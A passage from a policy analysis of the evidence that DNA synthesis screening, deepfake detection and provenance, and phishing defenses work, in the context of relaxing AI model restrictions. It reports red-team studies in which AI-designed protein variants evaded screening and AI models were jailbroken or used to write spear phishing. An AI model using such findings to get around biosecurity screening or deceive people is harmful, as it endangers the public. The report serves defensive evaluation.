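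Benchtop synthesizers are another gap because they make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, so a supplier may never see the sequence. Some years ago, *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warned that a new generation of these machines could greatly expand access to synthetic DNA within a decade. Gronvall notes that laboratories already have many of them. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free, automated screening software that is compatible with benchtop devices and keeps customers' sequences private. Coverage then depends on how many machines run such software, which a figure for the capacity of five companies in 2009 doesn't measure.

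### How well the software works

The accuracy of screening software is much better documented than screening coverage, and the evidence is more recent. Laird and colleagues report a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST assembled 999 short sequences, 499 from regulated bacteria and viruses and 500 from harmless ones. Four developers ran the unlabeled sequences through their own tools, and NIST ran them through two more. Every tool flagged at least 95 percent of the sequences of concern and classified at least 97 percent of the whole set correctly. All six tools matched NIST's classification on 92 percent of the sequences, and a majority vote of the six matched it on every sequence.

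NIST meant this as a baseline, so it tried to choose clear cases. Still, 43 of the 499 sequences of concern were missed by one or two tools, often because the developers and NIST interpreted the official guidelines differently. Agreement was lower on a larger, harder collection. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* compared four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences, including many from harmless relatives of controlled pathogens, and found that they agreed on more than 80 percent. Some of the disagreement arises because there is no settled definition of what the software should flag, and the project drew up a common rubric to reduce it. Without a shared definition, two suppliers could both report 97 percent detection while counting different sequences as concerning.

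The NIST test also had no adversary. A Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, came closer to measuring effectiveness under attack. It examined whether AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening software would no longer recognize. The study used about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

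*‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool at first flagged only about 23 percent of the designs, and some versions of one toxin got past the software entirely. The researchers then worked with toolmakers and DNA suppliers on an update, after which the tools flagged an average of 72 percent of all the designs. The defense improved greatly while the AI capability stayed the same, which is the kind of change that could support a downgrade.

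The 72 percent counts both working and broken designs, and a redesigned protein that no longer works is no use to an attacker, so the remaining 28 percent is not the share of dangerous orders that would get through. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues followed up in the laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. Their results suggest that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and differ enough to evade the updated software. This is reassuring, though harmless proteins are only a proxy for dangerous ones, and the finding applies to the design tools of the time.

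According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team needed ten months to develop the update and distribute it to DNA suppliers worldwide. That is longer than the adaptation buffer, which recent estimates put at three to seven months. In this case there was no buffer, because the design tools were already open source when the work began. The defenders kept the weakness confidential while they fixed it, and they were fortunate that a small group with the right contacts had looked for it first.

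*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026) tested four of the updated tools on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences, which are harder to screen. The pieces came from 5,505 harmful proteins and 1,036 harmless ones. Two tools remained reliable on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Of the other two, one missed too many harmful sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The harmful designs were limited to those that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study, so the result shows whether detection holds up on shorter sequences, not the overall detection rate.

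Wittmann and colleagues conclude that the updated screening tools are effective against widely used design software. They expect the tools to become less effective as design software improves, because the tools look for similarity to known threats. Screening software that predicts what a sequence does would be less vulnerable, but none is ready for use. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a watermark that Google DeepMind has tried in AI-designed proteins, which could help suppliers recognize where a design came from. It would help only with designs from software that includes it.

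A regulator could therefore rely on a good detection result for a limited time, perhaps a year, and would need to repeat the test whenever design tools improved markedly. A drop below a set score could trigger the return of any restrictions that had been lifted.

All of these tests measure only the software, but a supplier's staff also have to investigate the orders it flags. Most of those orders will be harmless because almost all customers are legitimate. Suppose a supplier gets 10,000 orders a week, one of them is dangerous, and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff would have to check about 100 flagged orders, at most one of them dangerous. Laird and colleagues warn that false alarms can tire reviewers and lead them to miss real threats. A full test would involve placing realistic orders with suppliers and recording whether the DNA arrived. Monrad and colleagues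 want 90 percent of suppliers to pass realistic tests by 2030. If that means 90 percent of those that screen, a market that just met both of their goals would still have 28 percent of suppliers either not screening or failing the test.

### The supplier that does not screen

If a buyer picks a supplier at random, in proportion to capacity, the chance of being caught is coverage multiplied by the detection rate. With the traditional figure of 80 percent for coverage, and assuming that suppliers who screen catch 97 percent of dangerous orders, that chance is 0.80 × 0.97, or 77.6 percent. As the table shows, these averages matter little for a buyer who knows which supplier does not screen, because that buyer has no chance of being caught at this step.

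| Coverage | Detection where suppliers screen | Chance of catching a random buyer | Chance of catching a buyer who knows a supplier that does not screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 77.6% | 0% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| 100% | 97% | 97% | No such supplier exists |

Perfect software would add 2.4 percentage points for the random buyer, while full coverage would add 19.4. For the informed buyer, nothing changes until every reachable supplier screens, meaning every supplier that can make the material and would sell it to this buyer. A careless company that sells only to a few established hospitals may therefore add little risk.

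IFP disagrees that coverage has to be complete. Its strategy relies on buyers not knowing who screens. A buyer who doesn't know faces something like the 77.6 percent, and being caught could mean a visit from the police as well as a refused order. That may deter many people from trying. Monrad and colleagues therefore list "strategic ambiguity" among their four conditions for success, along with coverage, effectiveness, and cheap and easy access for legitimate customers.

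The argument is sound, but it makes the defense depend on keeping secret which suppliers don't screen. If half of all would-be attackers could find out, the average chance of catching one would fall from 77.6 to 38.8 percent, with no change in coverage or software. Those who find out are also likely to be the more capable and determined ones. An AI model that is good at research might make finding out easier, so a downgrade could weaken the secrecy it relied on.

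Ambiguity is also a problem for regulators, who need to know which suppliers screen poorly. One solution is to collect each supplier's results in confidence and publish only totals. The new US policy will make some information about individual suppliers public, because the government will publish a list of certified suppliers for researchers who must buy from them. A supplier that isn't on the list may still screen, but as the list becomes more complete, absence from it will be stronger evidence that a supplier screens poorly.

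For a risk classification, the least careful reachable supplier matters more than the average. Suppose a downgrade would triple the number of people able to make a serious attempt. The share of orders that get through would have to fall from 22.4 percent to about 7.5 percent to keep the number of successful orders the same. With 97 percent detection, coverage would have to rise from 80 to a little over 95 percent. This assumes that buyers choose suppliers at random. If most serious attackers are well informed, raising coverage from 80 to 95 percent achieves almost nothing, and a regulator would have to show that no reachable supplier ships without checking.

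### The rules in December 2026

Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be misused. Private organizations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued its first guidelines in 2010. In April 2024, the White House issued a framework requiring researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that follow it (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). An executive order of May 5, 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework.

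The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. When it takes full effect in October 2027, people and organizations with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from certified "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with NIST-verified software, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, identifies the main change as the move from suppliers vouching for themselves to verification by NIST.

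NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* considers this a workable system with real penalties. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. NIST will run adversarial tests of screening software and suppliers, which could produce the supplier-level evidence that is now missing. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, and new machines may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorized.

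But the policy applies only to buyers who take federal money, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier with both kinds of customers may screen them all but does not have to, and one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The rules also exclude machines already in use. According to 王, the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but does not require it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the policy, hopes it will lead suppliers to screen every customer. In the earlier arithmetic, the policy will probably raise both coverage and detection but still leave some suppliers that do not screen, which an informed buyer would look for.

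The executive policy may not last, either, because a future administration can revise it and NIST's duties depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding is certain. A regulator who lowered a classification because of this policy would need to reconsider if the government withdrew the policy or left NIST unable to run the tests.

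Congress could close the gap for private buyers. Both chambers have bipartisan bills, and NTI wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every provider selling to US customers to screen orders and undergo audits and adversarial tests. A separate bill would direct NIST to develop technical standards.

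The proposals have unusual support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since it would impose the same costs on their competitors. The AI companies may be sincere about the danger, but they would also benefit if better screening later helped justify lighter restrictions on their models.

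Screening rules vary outside the United States. The UK has guidance, and the European Union is considering screening as part of proposed biotechnology legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines these efforts and one in New Zealand. It suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to meet the US standard to sell to American laboratories, and many might then apply it to all their orders. Hopkins recommends aligning US rules with international ISO standards and building on NIST's tests. The US standard would put no pressure on suppliers that don't want American customers, though, and an attacker might order from one of them.

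### Defenses after screening fails

Screening lowers the chance that someone obtains dangerous material. If it fails, the damage depends on how quickly health authorities notice an outbreak, how well people can protect themselves in the meantime, and how soon a vaccine is available. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one of many defenses, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum also says in its brief that later protections should count, but gives no method for measuring them.

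For disease surveillance, the most useful measure is probably the time from the first infection to its detection. Suppose infections double every five days. One infection becomes 64 after 30 days and about 1,000 after 50, so detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier would leave health workers with a sixteenth as many cases to trace. Coverage also matters, as it does for DNA suppliers, because an outbreak can grow unnoticed in a region without testing and then spread to one that has it.

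COVID-19 provides a well-known benchmark for the speed of vaccine development. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators in the UK and the US authorized the first vaccines that had completed large trials in December, about eleven months later. That was very fast by historical standards but far too slow to stop a disease whose cases double every few days, and most people waited longer for a dose. A regulator would need to know how quickly manufacturers could now produce enough doses for the whole population, and whether existing vaccine methods would work against an unfamiliar pathogen.

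Workers have to rely on protective equipment until then. A government can count its respirators and calculate how long they would last. If 5 million essential workers each use one disposable respirator a day, a stockpile of 100 million lasts 20 days. Covering eleven months would take about 1.65 billion, or fewer if they were reusable. But only exercises and inspections can show whether the respirators fit, still filter properly after years in storage, and would reach workers in time.

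Natural outbreaks provide data on how well these later defenses work, whereas the first sign that screening has failed may be a successful attack. Health authorities can check how long past outbreaks took to detect, when equipment ran out and how fast vaccines arrived. These records are a useful baseline, but an attacker might choose a pathogen or place for which defenses are unusually weak. There also seems to be no equivalent of NIST's blinded test for a whole pandemic response. Scores that rate countries' health security cover parts of it, but they are mostly based on preparation rather than performance.

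A regulator could deal with some of this uncertainty by classifying known and novel threats separately, as Anthropic already does in its thresholds. For a known pathogen, suppliers have a reference sequence to screen against, and there may be a stockpiled vaccine. A novel pathogen designed with an AI system's help has neither. Evidence that justifies relaxing restrictions on AI help with known threats could therefore leave the case for restricting help with novel ones almost unchanged.

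## Deepfake detection and proof of origin

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to pass for real. Much of the software that detects deepfakes, like DNA screening software, looks for similarity to known threats. It checks a file for traces that AI generators tend to leave, such as odd skin textures or lips that don't quite match the words. The other main defense is to attach a record of origin when a camera or an AI tool creates the file. This record can be a watermark (a signal hidden in the picture or sound) or signed metadata (a note stored with the file that nobody can change without invalidating its digital signature).

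### How well detectors work on real deepfakes

Researchers often score a detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and a perfect detector gets 100 percent.

Many deepfake detectors get near-perfect scores on academic test sets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The AUC of open-source models was on average 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than in their original tests, and many were little better than guessing. The best commercial tools did better, with accuracies of 78 percent on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on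 images. But none reached 90 percent, the team's low-end estimate for trained human analysts, who can also look for a file's original source.

These figures are biased in both directions. People tended to submit files they couldn't judge for themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a typical social media feed. The audio score may be too high, because the team used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Some of the open-source failure was also fixable. Retraining the best open-source video model on part of the collection raised its AUC from 63 to 82 percent. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) later tuned a simple open image detector better and got 81 percent accuracy, almost matching the best commercial tool.

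Newer tests show progress on images but not much on video. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, September 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and real material that people had accused of being fake. The most accurate commercial tools classified about 93.5 percent of the images and 77.3 percent of the videos correctly. However, about 81.5 percent of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial video tools. Several vendors advertise accuracy above 98 percent, but four of the tools tested scored below 65 percent.

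*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 tools on 100 images chosen to be difficult. Commercial detectors typically did best, followed by general-purpose AI models that can view images, and then open-source detectors. Some tools ranked fakes above real images quite reliably (a high AUC) but still gave poor yes-or-no answers because their default cutoff was in the wrong place. A customer who relied on that cutoff would get less protection than the AUC suggests.

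Governments have started their own evaluations. *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* (February 2026) describes a UK framework that tests tools on impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. The results, still pending at that date, are meant to set standards for industry. NIST's *GenAI* program describes a benchmark in which testers modify realistic fakes to get them past detectors. This would come closer to measuring effectiveness under attack, but the program hasn't reported scores yet.

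### Why a good score expires

A detector that has learned the traces of one generator may miss the output of another that works differently. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed this with 2,420 synthetic clips of people speaking in public, made with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. They tested nine academic detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The detectors had AUCs between 76 and 94 percent on a 2025 test set of face swaps and talking heads, but between 44 and 70 percent on the new clips.

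Retraining on newer clips had mixed results. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC rose to at least 93 percent on three of the four commercial generators but fell from 71 to 70 percent on the fourth, Kling 3.0. When they used clips from a different generator, LTX 2.3, the detector's average AUC across all generators fell from 76 to 72 percent. Defenders therefore can't assume that training on current fakes will help them detect next year's fakes or those from other current generators.

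Some new methods may generalize better. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) reports that earlier detectors failed on clips from OpenAI's Sora 2, while its method reached an average AUC of 94 percent. That test covered only three people. Because the method is personalized, it is presumably more practical for protecting a well-known executive than for checking a video of a stranger.

Real photos are changing too. Modern phones use neural networks to remove noise and merge several exposures, so an ordinary photo can contain traces similar to those an AI generator leaves. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026) warn in *LAION-Mobile* that detectors may increasingly mistake such photos for fakes.

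The most informative test for a regulator would use only generators released after the detector's last update. The score would be a rough forecast of how well the detector will do on the next new generator. As with DNA screening, a downgrade that relied on detection would need a reinstatement trigger tied to these tests.

### How often people notice

People do not make up for the software's weaknesses. The meta-analysis *As good as chance* combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5 percent, with a margin of error wide enough to include 50 percent, which is chance. The average was 62 percent for audio, 57 for video, 53 for images and 52 for text. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and got 56.1 percent. They concluded that people do beat chance,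 but a six-point advantage is of little practical use.

Newer fakes seem harder to spot, at least in video. In the study by Shykula and colleagues, volunteers recognized 52.6 percent of the recent synthetic clips, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two other collections. They correctly accepted 76 percent of the real clips, so they were not just guessing. But when LTX 2.3 had made a clip from a real starting image, they answered "fake" 25 percent of the time, about as often as for real footage. Several detectors did fairly well on these clips, so software can sometimes find traces that people cannot see. The volunteers were mostly students at technical universities and watched five-second clips without sound, so the rates may differ for other people and longer videos.

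Training helps somewhat. Accuracy averaged 65 percent in the experiments in *As good as chance* that used training, software support or similar aids, and 62 percent in the comparable experiments that Stockner and colleagues reviewed. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained participants to look for certain flaws in AI-generated faces and found no significant loss of accuracy five months later. They also found that faces from newer generators were not always harder to spot. But the most effective training generally covered the flaws of a single generator, so it may need updating as often as the software does.

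### What the base rate does to accuracy

Even a detector that stayed accurate could be of little use for scanning everything people upload. A platform might check a million videos, of which 1,000 are fake, with a detector that catches 95 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of real videos. The detector would catch 950 fakes but also flag 19,980 of the 999,000 real videos, so only about 4.5 percent of its alarms would be correct.

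| Fakes caught | Real videos cleared | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 100% | 98% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 99.9% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 95% | 99.99% | 950 | about 100 | 90% |

Catching every fake would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, because nearly all the alarms come from real videos. The detector would have to flag no more than about one real video in 10,000 for nine in ten alarms to be correct.

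A regulator should therefore set separate limits on the share of real files a tool may flag and the share of fakes it may miss, rather than a single accuracy target. On this platform, a program that called every video real would catch no fakes but be 99.9 percent accurate, while the detector in the example would be only 98 percent accurate. Checking the limit on false alarms takes a very large test. A detector would have to flag none of about 30,000 real videos to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it flags fewer than one in 10,000. The *DF26* collection has 271 real videos, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent.

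Real detectors can have far higher error rates than those in the example. Von Stryk and Keuper tested twelve academic detectors on real smartphone photos. With cutoffs set on modern AI images, the detectors each flagged between 17 and 91 percent of the photos as fake. In a separate test, with each detector allowed to flag 5 percent of real images, none caught more than 13.5 percent of the fakes. If one image in 1,000 were fake, only about 0.3 percent of the images flagged by a detector with that top catch rate would be fake. The study did not include commercial tools, and most of the photos came from older phones, so it does not show how well the best current products would work on photos from current phones.

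The same detector can be much more useful where fakes are common. If a bank's fraud team examines 1,000 suspicious video calls and 100 are fake, the detector would flag 95 of the fakes and 18 of the real calls, so 84 percent of its alarms would be correct. An accuracy target should therefore specify where people will use the tool and how common fakes are there.

### How many files carry a record of origin

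Records of origin avoid some of these problems because they don't require anyone to judge a file by its pixels. C2PA, the coalition whose work OpenAI cited when it dropped persuasion from its framework, publishes an open standard for signed metadata that can list the camera or AI system that made a file and the edits since then. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that the standard was not designed to determine whether content is authentic. Software can check whether someone has tampered with the record or with certain parts of the file, but a camera could produce a valid record for a photo of a screen showing a deepfake.

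*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that adding a record of origin is voluntary and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a file is real or that it is fake. A viewer benefits only if the camera or generator adds the record and the platform keeps it, reads it and displays a label.

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023, and other makers have since added it. But people take more than 90 percent of photographs with smartphones, according to von Stryk and Keuper, so coverage depends mostly on phones. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that C2PA certifies products that follow its standard. A regulator could count those products, but the share of new photos that carry a C2PA record would be a better measure.

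OpenAI and Google add C2PA records to the images they generate, while Meta AI uses a metadata field from IPTC, the press standards body. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognized some Meta AI images from this field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Two companies can therefore mark their own images and read marks on others without recognizing each other's.

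Two audits by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, measured how often platforms label AI-generated posts. For *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* (October 2025), reporters published 516 such posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169, or 33 percent, and Pinterest had the highest rate at 55 percent. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

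These were easy cases, because the files came from large companies' tools and the auditors wanted the platforms to label them. Someone who wants to deceive can avoid labeling by taking a screenshot first or by using an open-weight generator without a watermark, just as a determined attacker can order DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen. Lin and colleagues add that partial labeling may lead people to trust whatever has no label.

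Records are more promising for proving that real content is real. If a news agency signs all its footage, viewers have a reason to doubt an unsigned clip attributed to it. This requires high coverage only among honest publishers, who have an interest in cooperating.

New laws should raise coverage. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. It requires providers of publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly users to add origin information to images, video and audio, and to offer a tool for detecting their own output (TechInformed, *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*). Violations carry civil penalties, and further duties for large platforms and device makers will follow in 2027 and 2028 (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). State lawmakers are already considering changes. In the European Union,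 providers had until December 2, 2026 to make their AI-generated content detectable in some way.

Early compliance was poor. In August, Indicator published *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, for which it and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 providers large enough to fall under the California law. Seven appeared to have no public detection tool. Only one provider had a tool that recognized every image from its own generator.

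Watermarks are a model safeguard because the AI company adds them. Platforms' labels are a defense in society, but they often depend on those watermarks. If a downgrade let companies stop marking their output, platforms would lose that signal. Any downgrade based partly on evidence from labels would therefore have to keep the marking requirement.

### Separate measures for separate harms

The UK government estimates that people shared about eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from half a million two years earlier. That figure is a poor measure of harm because it counts a harmless joke the same as a fraud. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers have mostly prepared for the wrong kind of deepfake. Of 389 papers on detecting a particular kind of threat, 71 percent dealt with videos of public figures, and only one dealt mainly with sexual images that people make of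 classmates, colleagues or acquaintances. Raza's search covered security conferences thinly, so it may have missed some work, but the imbalance is large. Payment fraud, election deception and sexual images call for different defenses, and a detector's score is not the best measure for any of them.

In 2024 criminals used deepfakes to impersonate everyone else on a video call with an employee of the engineering firm Arup, who then sent them $25 million. A call-back check is meant to stop this kind of fraud. The employee hangs up and calls the supposed requester on a number the company already has, so it doesn't matter how convincing the video was. A regulator could measure the share of large payments that require such a check and how often employees carry it out when a tester stages an urgent request with a cloned voice.

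Outcome data for fraud are growing but hard to interpret. Raza reports that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has recorded a rapid rise in fraud involving synthetic media, with losses in the billions of dollars. However, some voice-clone fraud is counted as business email scams, so the true total is uncertain. Scams against families, such as a fake call from a grandchild in trouble, account for more reported incidents than corporate cases like Arup's. Better payment controls at companies would not protect these victims, so the regulator would need separate figures for households.

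For election deception, the speed of correction matters most. It would be useful to measure the time between a fake's first appearance and a credible correction, and the share of its audience that sees the correction before voting. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a 2024 national election in the United States, India, Indonesia or the United Kingdom, or the vote for the European Parliament. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, rather than detection software, caught most of the fakes. This is encouraging, but it is hard to know what changed people's votes, and the finding covers only video. The most cited possible exception is an audio recording from Slovakia, which appeared in September 2023 during the media silence before the election, when a correction was especially hard to spread.

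Sexual deepfakes harm victims even when everyone knows they are fake. A perfect detector or a clear label would not restore a victim's privacy, so the relevant measures are how many people become victims, how quickly platforms remove the images, and how often copies reappear. According to Raza, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material, assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. More reports or more searching could explain part of this roughly 260-fold rise, but probably not all of it. In South Korea, a wave of deepfakes that came to light in August 2024 involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and most of the suspects police identified were minors.

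Lawmakers have moved toward requiring removal and punishing offenders. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Biometric Update's *New UK deepfake detection testing framework, challenge aim to meet crisis head-on* reports that the UK has made it illegal to create or request intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent. But removal rules work best on public platforms. In South Korea the images spread mainly through encrypted messaging, where a platform may never see them and recipients can keep copies.

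One image or video generator can serve all three purposes, so evidence about one harm cannot justify a downgrade for the whole capability. Strong results on call-back checks might support looser limits on realistic voices and faces for business use. They would not justify letting a model make sexual images of real people, and a regulator could keep restricting those images however well companies protect their payments.

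## Resistance to AI-written phishing

A call-back check can stop a fraudulent payment even when the employee believes the request. Phishing defenses also vary in how much they rely on people's judgment. Some need people to recognize the fraud and ignore it, while others use a login that criminals can't get into even with a stolen password and one-time code. A regulator should measure the two separately, because better writing makes people easier to fool but doesn't help an attacker get past a login that has no password to steal.

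### How often people click on AI-written messages

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could carry out spear phishing, which targets a particular person, without human help. The study recruited 101 people, largely through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For one group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed a message. In that group 54 percent clicked on the link, the same share as in a group that received messages from human experts. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56 percent clicked. The rate for ordinary spam was 12 percent. The automated messages cost about four cents each, whereas researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes.

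Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the automated messages could be between about 35 and 72 percent. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same trial and adds no newer click rates.

A second study, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study shows that AI-written emails can fool older adults, but it included no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they fool people more often than ordinary scams do.

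*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial with 7,741 university employees. Given only an email address, the researchers' software looked up the person online and wrote a tailored message for about three cents.

| Type of message | People targeted | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
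| Personalized by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The 10 percent figure probably underestimates what attackers could achieve, because the university trains its staff regularly and had warned them that an exercise was coming. The messages also came from small open-weight models running on a single graphics card, and stronger models would likely do better. However, the trial may overstate how much personalization adds. Everyone who got a personalized message had public information online, while most people who got a generic one did not. As a check, the team sent generic messages to 600 people with public information, and in one subgroup the click rate reached 7.6 percent.

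The three studies' rates of 54, 11 and 10 percent do not form a trend, because the recipients, warnings and messages all differed. Comparing AI with humans within a single trial is more informative. In the 2024 study, the AI matched the human experts, but those experts wrote one message for their whole group. In the 2026 trial, a security researcher spent seven minutes on each target and did more than twice as well as the AI.

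Other studies ask people to judge emails instead of measuring whether they click, partly because sending convincing attacks to real people raises ethical problems. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written spear phishing as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. But people may behave differently in a busy inbox than when asked to judge an email.

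Mail filters may not catch the phishing emails that people miss. Czybik and colleagues exempted their messages from the university's spam filter during the trial. When they ran 3,949 of the emails through the filter, it flagged one. Language models may make better filters. In the 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15 percent, which would make the filter unusable in an office where most mail is genuine. Heiding and Lermen add that attackers can use the same models to rewrite a message until it passes.

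### How little training changed

Many organizations train their staff against phishing by sending them simulated phishing emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organization. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees each received one simulated message a month. The organization had randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

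On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The mandatory yearly security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just completed it failed about as often as those who were overdue. The results were weak partly because people ignored the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed fewer than 24 percent of them. Those who finished interactive training were 19 percent less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

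The content of the message mattered far more. Only 1.8 percent of recipients fell for a fake request to reset an Outlook password, while 30.8 percent fell for a fake notice about a change to the vacation policy. An organization could therefore report a 17-fold improvement by switching from the vacation message to the password message, without any change in its staff. Dameff (2025) writes in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" A regulator comparing click rates between organizations or years would have to choose the messages itself and keep their difficulty constant, which is hard when AI keeps changing what a typical attack looks like.

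People who resist one phishing message may fall for a later one. In the first month of the San Diego study, 9.7 percent of employees failed, and by the eighth month 56 percent had failed at least once.

### The chance of at least one failure

An attacker who wants to get into a company's network may need only one employee to make a mistake. If each of *n* people independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them fails is

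1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 500 employees and a 2 percent failure rate, the chance that nobody fails is 0.98^500, or about 0.004 percent, so at least one failure is almost certain. If the company cut the rate to 0.1 percent, far below any rate in these trials, the chance of at least one failure would still be about 39 percent.

| Failure rate per person | Expected failures among 500 | At least one failure among 500 | At least one failure among 20 |
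|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | over 99.99% | 88% |
| 4% | 20 | over 99.99% | 56% |
| 2% | 10 | over 99.99% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 39% | 2% |
| 0.002% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.04% |

A company with 500 employees would need a failure rate of about one in 50,000 to reduce the chance that at least one of them falls for a single phishing message to 1 percent. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, an attacker who sent all of them a different message every month would have a 99.8 percent chance of at least one success within a year.

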